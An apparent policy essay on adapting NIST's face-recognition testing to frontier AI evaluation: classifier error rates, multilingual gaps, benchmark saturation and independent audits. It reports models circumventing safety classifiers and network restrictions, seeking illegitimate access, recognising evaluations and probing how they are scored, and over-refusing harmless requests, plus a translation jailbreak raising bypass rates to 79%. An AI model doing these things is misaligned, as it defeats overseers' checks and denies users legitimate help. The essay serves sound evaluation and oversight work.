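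The federation mainly objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would keep the tests classified. It would take longer, but the federation thinks the delay is manageable.

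The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government has created it anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the government reportedly cleared a wider release. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but the sequence suggests companies had good reason to treat government requests as mandatory. Outsiders can't tell whether test results led to either decision, or whether the same results would have blocked another company's model.

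Officials finished the detailed framework for these tests in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not released it. The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of substance in them blacked out.

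The terms of access are also unclear. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason. Without the terms, readers of a pre-release test's results can't know how long the testers had, whether the model's safeguards were switched off, or whether the developer could object to publication. Test items are often private as well. CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench but does not publish the tasks.

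There are good reasons for some of this. Published test items soon end up in training data, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. These are much better reasons to withhold the tasks and the methods of attack than to withhold the terms of an agreement, the number of tasks or the margin of error. They hardly apply to the reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI had been publishing without obvious harm. A letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) published in June raised the reported halt with two White House officials and praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones.

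The secrecy may also affect Britain. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute depends on that sharing to test models before release.

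## Which methods carry over to frontier AI models, and which do not

The White House's 2019 update to its AI research strategy pointed to NIST's face recognition tests (FRVT) as an example to follow, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. may expand biometric and AI benchmarking as national strategy updated*. In April 2023 the AI developer Anthropic urged Congress, in *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, to give NIST's AI programmes 22 more staff and $15 million above their 2023 funding so that NIST could build a similar voluntary testbed for large language models. Developers could use it to look for risks before release and compare their models with the best available. Anthropic argued that FRVT had shown such a testbed can make products safer and push developers to compete.

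*marcel2's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who cite FRVT overestimate NIST, because many of the qualities that matter in a language model are subjective and have many dimensions. It adds that government moves slowly compared with AI, and marcel2 would prefer that federal money go to private and academic benchmarks, perhaps through prizes. The government also had an unusual asset for testing face recognition in its millions of labelled mugshots and visa photos, and it has no comparable advantage in text.

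The face tests combine several methods, though, and some suit AI models much better than others.

| Method | In NIST's face tests | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two error rates at one threshold | False matches and false non-matches | False alarms and misses of a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests |
| Known right answers | Identity records | Agreed labels, a program that runs, or a trial with people |
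| Hidden data | Photos on NIST's own computers | Private questions, often sent to the developer's servers |
| Fixed software | A compiled library that gives the same output every time | One version of a model with particular instructions, tools and safeguards |
| Repeated measurement | Old and new algorithms on the same photos | Old and new models on linked sets of questions |
| Pass marks | None from NIST | Mostly the developer's own thresholds |

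### Counting a safeguard's errors

The safety classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests and blocks them, is the part of a frontier AI product most like face recognition. Anthropic tells its users that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5. A less capable model may answer the requests they block.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. At the threshold the service uses, its classifier flags 0.1% of harmless requests and misses 10% of dangerous ones.

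| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous requests | 90 | 10 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

Only about one blocked request in 112 is dangerous, for the same reason that most alarms from an airport watchlist are false. The blocking may still be worthwhile. If a lower threshold caught five more dangerous requests but raised the false alarm rate to 1%, the company would annoy 90,000 more people a day, or 18,000 for each additional dangerous request caught. It might accept this if a missed request could help someone build a biological weapon. False alarms also do less harm if blocked requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused outright.

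Anthropic has had to choose between blocking more harmless requests and missing more dangerous ones with real users. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company checked that the new classifier would still generally catch dangerous requests, but it gave no miss rate for either version. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient threshold. Anthropic had earlier introduced a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) doesn't say how much more. CAISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards, but the post gives only CAISI's general verdict.

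NIST publishes both error rates, misses and false alarms, at one threshold. This practice would carry over to frontier models, and a single overall miss rate would be of little use to an attacker. Developers already publish both kinds of error for some test sets. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on a test of prohibited requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Ranking models on the first figure alone would favor those that refuse too much.

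#### Attackers who try again

A false alarm rate depends on which requests the tester chooses, just as FERET's error rates depended on the photos. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one safeguard had a false alarm rate of 1.5% on exam-style chemistry questions and 26% on harder chemistry questions from GPQA. A company with many chemists among its users would learn little from an average over ordinary traffic.

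Misses are harder to measure because attackers adapt. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Real attempts to get past a safeguard aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than independence would predict, and one who keeps repeating the same trick may succeed less often. NIST faced a mild version of this problem in its 2019 report, when it replaced random impostors with people of the same sex, age and origin. But the photos in that test were fixed, while an attacker can change a prompt after each refusal. Testers should therefore report a safeguard's miss rate together with how hard the attackers tried, such as the number of attempts or hours of work. Biometric testing offers little help with measuring that effort.

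The trade-off curve also requires a score and a threshold. A classifier normally has both, but when refusals come from the model itself, the tester sees only the answer and can plot just one point.

### One threshold, many languages

The overall error rates in the invented example can hide a large difference between users, for instance if 90% of the requests are in English and the rest are in one other language.

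| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 8,999,910 | 999,990 |
| False alarms | 5,400 (0.06%) | 4,600 (0.46%) |
| Dangerous requests | 90 | 10 |
| Misses | 7 (8%) | 3 (30%) |

The totals are the same as before, but a harmless request in the second language is nearly eight times as likely to trigger an alarm. The difference in misses is much less certain, because three misses in ten is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

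In face recognition, a high false match rate for one group mostly endangers members of that group, but a safeguard that misses dangerous requests in one language endangers everybody, because an attacker can translate a request into that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated dangerous English prompts into languages with little training data. Translation raised the share of prompts that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The miss rate in the worst language may therefore matter more than the average.

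#### What the language studies found

Sabadin and colleagues also ran five moderation systems, each at one setting, on public hate speech tests in eleven languages. They counted how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it, and how often it missed hateful sentences that contain no slurs. The table gives some of the results.

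| System | Harmless flagged: English | Arabic | Hindi | Hate missed: English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online, so a keyword list in Hindi script matched none of them. Anyone who looked only at the left half of the table would conclude that all three systems treated Hindi speakers best. Readers could be misled in the same way by NIST's results for black and white women. Reporting both kinds of error fixes the problem in both cases.

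These rates would be far lower on ordinary traffic, because the test writers chose sentences that are easy to confuse. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are also meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. The researchers work for Tuteliq, a moderation company that would gain if others adopted their view of the problem, though they tested none of its products and released their data.

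They also measured how well each system ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. This measure, the area under the ROC curve that FERET's testers used, is the chance that a random hateful sentence scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A larger version of Qwen3Guard raised the average in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and Hindi stayed at 0.54. The larger model was better on average but more uneven across languages, so a developer can't assume that general progress will close the gap.

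#### Gaps that arise by chance

With small test sets, some language will always look badly served, even when the true error rates are equal. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. On average, the worst language looked 9.2 percentage points worse than the best with 100 test cases per language, and 4.6 points worse with 400. They recommend shuffling the results among languages many times to see how large a gap chance produces. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap between languages in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so it was real. Its gap in false flags was 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 expected by chance, which is no evidence of a difference.

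NIST could borrow this method, since its summary measures single out the worst of 50 groups. The required sample sizes are also feasible. An 80% chance of detecting one language that is ten points worse than the rest requires about 200 cases per language, and a five-point difference requires about 800. Many studies have far fewer. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compares a moderation system's false positives on English items with those on items whose language the software couldn't identify. The second group had two false positives among 12 harmless items, and the study had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed.

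Some developers don't run every test in multiple languages. For an abridged evaluation of Opus 4.1, Anthropic tested single requests only in English, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*.

#### Other groups, and a third kind of error

Error rates also differ by dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard American English at every threshold, so an operator could not have removed the disparity by changing the threshold.

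The result can also depend on how testers define the group. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models refused more often when users said they were Black, but this increase almost disappeared when the users wrote in African American English. A study using only one of these labels would have reached a different conclusion, much as NIST's results might have changed if it had recorded ethnicity instead of birthplace. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped harmful requests by the people they targeted. Models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. Refusing was the right response in that test, so groups with lower refusal rates were less protected.

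*TukaBench* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and the models often refused nearly half of them. They also gave more incoherent or irrelevant answers in the African languages than in English. A tester who counted only refusals would miss these answers. AI testers could count them as failures, as NIST does when software can't extract features from a photo.

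### When nobody knows the right answer

In 2018, wrong identities and unusable photos had become NIST's main problem, but they affected only about 0.2% of its searches. Labels for dangerous text are much less reliable. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built a safety test in 13 languages by asking five AI models whether each item broke a written rule, and kept only items on which at least four models agreed. People who labelled a sample agreed with the models 81.6% of the time.

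Some of the disagreement is probably due to careless or confused annotators, but with labels this uncertain, a difference of a point or two between classifiers means little. Dropping the items on which models disagreed also removes the borderline cases, where safeguards are most likely to fail. People also disagree with each other. In the French part of the hate speech test that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

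NIST's practice of inspecting failures and publishing both raw and corrected error rates carries over well to frontier models. This may be easier with text than with mugshots, since two mugshots that look alike might show twins.

#### From a quiz to a weapon

A dangerous capability is harder to establish than a dangerous request. To conclude that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, a tester has to show that:

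1. the model gives correct answers about laboratory work;
2. an untrained person can get those answers and understand them;
3. that person can carry out the steps with real equipment;
4. the steps lead to a weapon the person couldn't have made without the model.

Most benchmarks test only the first step. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* warns that a good benchmark score doesn't always mean reliable performance in practice.

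Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the second and third steps in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They registered their statistical analysis plan before learning who had used AI, and independent judges assessed the outcomes. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks, although such models had outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks.

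The laboratory trial is the counterpart of a scenario test in face recognition. Its results differed from those of the written benchmarks, as Wayman and colleagues would have expected. Neither a benchmark score nor a developer's estimate of what its users might be able to do can replace the trial.

But the trial can't rule out a modest effect. With two groups of about 76 people and a success rate near 50%, a difference must be roughly 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. The result also goes out of date quickly. By August 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. A face recognition customer can keep using the tested version for years, but the models in a laboratory trial may be outdated by the time the results are published. Nobody can responsibly run the fourth step,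 the operational test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows what a developer can do when it lacks a definite answer. One of its thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model meets this threshold, and treats Opus 5 as if it does. This is a sensible precaution, but it rests on a judgment about risk rather than a measurement.

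#### Where the answer is clear

marcel2's objection is weaker for software and hacking. A translated program runs correctly or it doesn't, and an attacker either has control of a network or hasn't. The British test of Claude Mythos Preview had an outcome as definite as a face match, even though its undefended network was unrealistic.

NIST's face recognition methods carry over least well to tests of a model's intentions. Scheming evaluations test whether a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Methods from psychology and medicine are more useful here than those from face recognition, because testers must first decide what would count as evidence.

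### Hidden questions and changing software

NIST can keep its test photos secret because developers send it their software. CAISI can keep its test questions secret in the same way when it tests open-weight models. But many frontier models run only on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the questions there. FERET's officials were in roughly the same position in 1994, when the test photos were on the developers' own computers. An official can't easily check that a data centre has deleted the questions.

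Face recognition has this gap too. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) points out that NIST doesn't test cloud services and that some vendors never submit. Its researchers tested five cloud services with recently published photos, which the vendors were less likely to have trained on. AI testers can do the same with new questions. For example, Anthropic gives May 2026 as the end of Opus 5's training knowledge, so questions written in June could not have been in that material. However, the questions stay new only until the next model, and nobody knows in advance how hard they are.

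Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic blocks certain websites when it runs BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. After publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found cases its first round of checks had missed, in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. It lowered one score from 83.97% to 83.73% and another from 86.81% to 86.57%. Publishing these small corrections follows the same good practice as NIST's change logs.

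#### What exactly did they test?

A language model's answers usually vary from one attempt to the next, unlike a face algorithm's scores. Testers can handle this by repeating each question, as NIST's AI 800-3 recommends. It's harder to decide what counts as the product being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards. A hacking test on Mythos could show how well the model can hack, while the same test on Fable would mainly show whether the safeguards work. The score also depends on the instructions and tools the model is given and how long it may work.

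A tester can record which version of a model it tested, much as NIST gives each algorithm a number. The record helps a buyer only if the developer keeps that version available or announces when it changes. NIST has an easier job because it holds the compiled library of each algorithm it tests.

#### Models that recognise a test

Detecting that it is being tested wouldn't help a face algorithm cheat, because it would still have to determine which pairs show the same person, but it might help a language model. Another commenter in marcel2's thread argues that a model can either be trained on any standard set of prompts or learn to recognise the set and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

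There is already evidence of the second possibility. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell evaluations from real use, even when its output doesn't mention this. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this had not yet distorted the results much, but expects later models to recognise tests better and mention it less. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that AI agents had tried to learn how an evaluation was scored.

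Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, but they also need evidence from real use. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. This monitoring is an operational test and, as is usual for such tests, can count only the behaviour it detects.

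#### Testing during training

Developers test many versions of a model while they train it. *nostalgebraist's shortform* argues that if a company uses the results to guide training and stops once enough tests pass, the released model is bound to pass. Passing would then no longer be good evidence that the model is safe. NIST limits this effect by making face recognition developers wait four months between submissions.

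Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* recommends more testing during development. It compares current practice to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when the maker can learn that the chip failed but not at which step. It also recommends that CAISI publish some evaluations alongside the classified ones. Frequent testing during development is compatible with keeping some tests hidden if different people hold different tests. Face recognition companies test on their own photos as often as they like, and NIST's tests on hidden photos show whether the improvement is real. A frontier developer could likewise use one set of tests in training and leave the final set to an outside tester who rarely reports back.

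### Measuring progress when the questions wear out

In July 2025 the best AI models scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026 the best score on a revised version was 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Although the problems had clear answers, within fourteen months they had become almost useless for comparing the best models.

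Public face recognition benchmarks also become less useful over time. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) shows scores levelling off on one after another as researchers explore them thoroughly, while NIST's evaluation continues. Two reasons for the difference are that NIST's test is secret and that it is large. On a 50-question test, the lowest measurable error rate above zero is 2%. With NIST's 154,549 mugshot searches, the error rate could fall tenfold more than once before there were too few errors to be useful. AI testers could write larger sets of easier questions to measure reliability, but writing 150,000 problems at the limit of human mathematics would be expensive.

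NIST measured progress since 2013 by running new algorithms on the old photos. But an AI tester who reuses an old benchmark may find that every new model gets nearly everything right. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points to test equating, which exam boards use to compare students who took different tests. The tester includes some old questions, called anchors, in the new test and uses them to put both tests on one scale.

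In the simplest version of the formula behind CAISI's capability estimates, a model's chance of solving a question depends only on the model's capability minus the question's difficulty. If a new model solves 73% of the anchor questions, which have a known difficulty of 0, its capability is estimated at 1. If it also solves half of the new questions, their difficulty is estimated at 1, and testers can use them as anchors for the next test.

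The method fails if the anchors leak. If the same model had seen some of them in training and solved 88% of the full set, the tester would put its capability at 2. Since the model still solves half of the new questions, the tester would also put their difficulty at 2. Progress would look twice as large as it was, and the error would carry over to later tests. Anchors therefore need even stricter secrecy than other questions, and testers should check that several groups of anchors give the same answer.

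Old models can serve as a second link between tests. An open-weight model doesn't change, so a laboratory could run it on every new test, much as a chemist checks an instrument with a standard sample. If its score on supposedly similar questions falls from 60% to 45%, the new questions are probably harder. CAISI already does something close to this when it reproduces a developer's published score before starting its own tests. NIST lists reference materials among the products of measurement science, and an open-weight model would be an inexpensive one. If a model runs only on a company's servers, laboratories can't use it this way after the company withdraws it.

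### Who sets the pass mark

NIST lets buyers set the pass marks for face recognition. Anthropic sets its own capability thresholds, runs most of the tests itself and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes its reasoning and uses some outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, but a company that wants to release a model still has an interest in the result.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to pass a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Checking whether a company followed its own safety rules is useful, but a company with lax rules could pass easily. To judge whether a model is safe enough, auditors would need a limit set by someone outside the company.

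Such a limit can fail if it covers only one kind of error. Virginia's face recognition law, for example, set no maximum for false positives. A law that required AI safeguards to stop 98% of dangerous requests would have the same flaw, since a developer could comply by blocking nearly everything on the subject, as Anthropic chose to do with biology when it launched Fable 5. A workable rule for a classifier would limit both missed dangerous requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones in each major language, and would specify how much effort attackers make in the test. Testers can already measure most of this.

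No such rule is yet possible for a model's ability to help build a weapon, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Until there is, an auditor can check whether the company chose its tests in advance, ran them on the version it released, reported the failures and let outsiders repeat the work.
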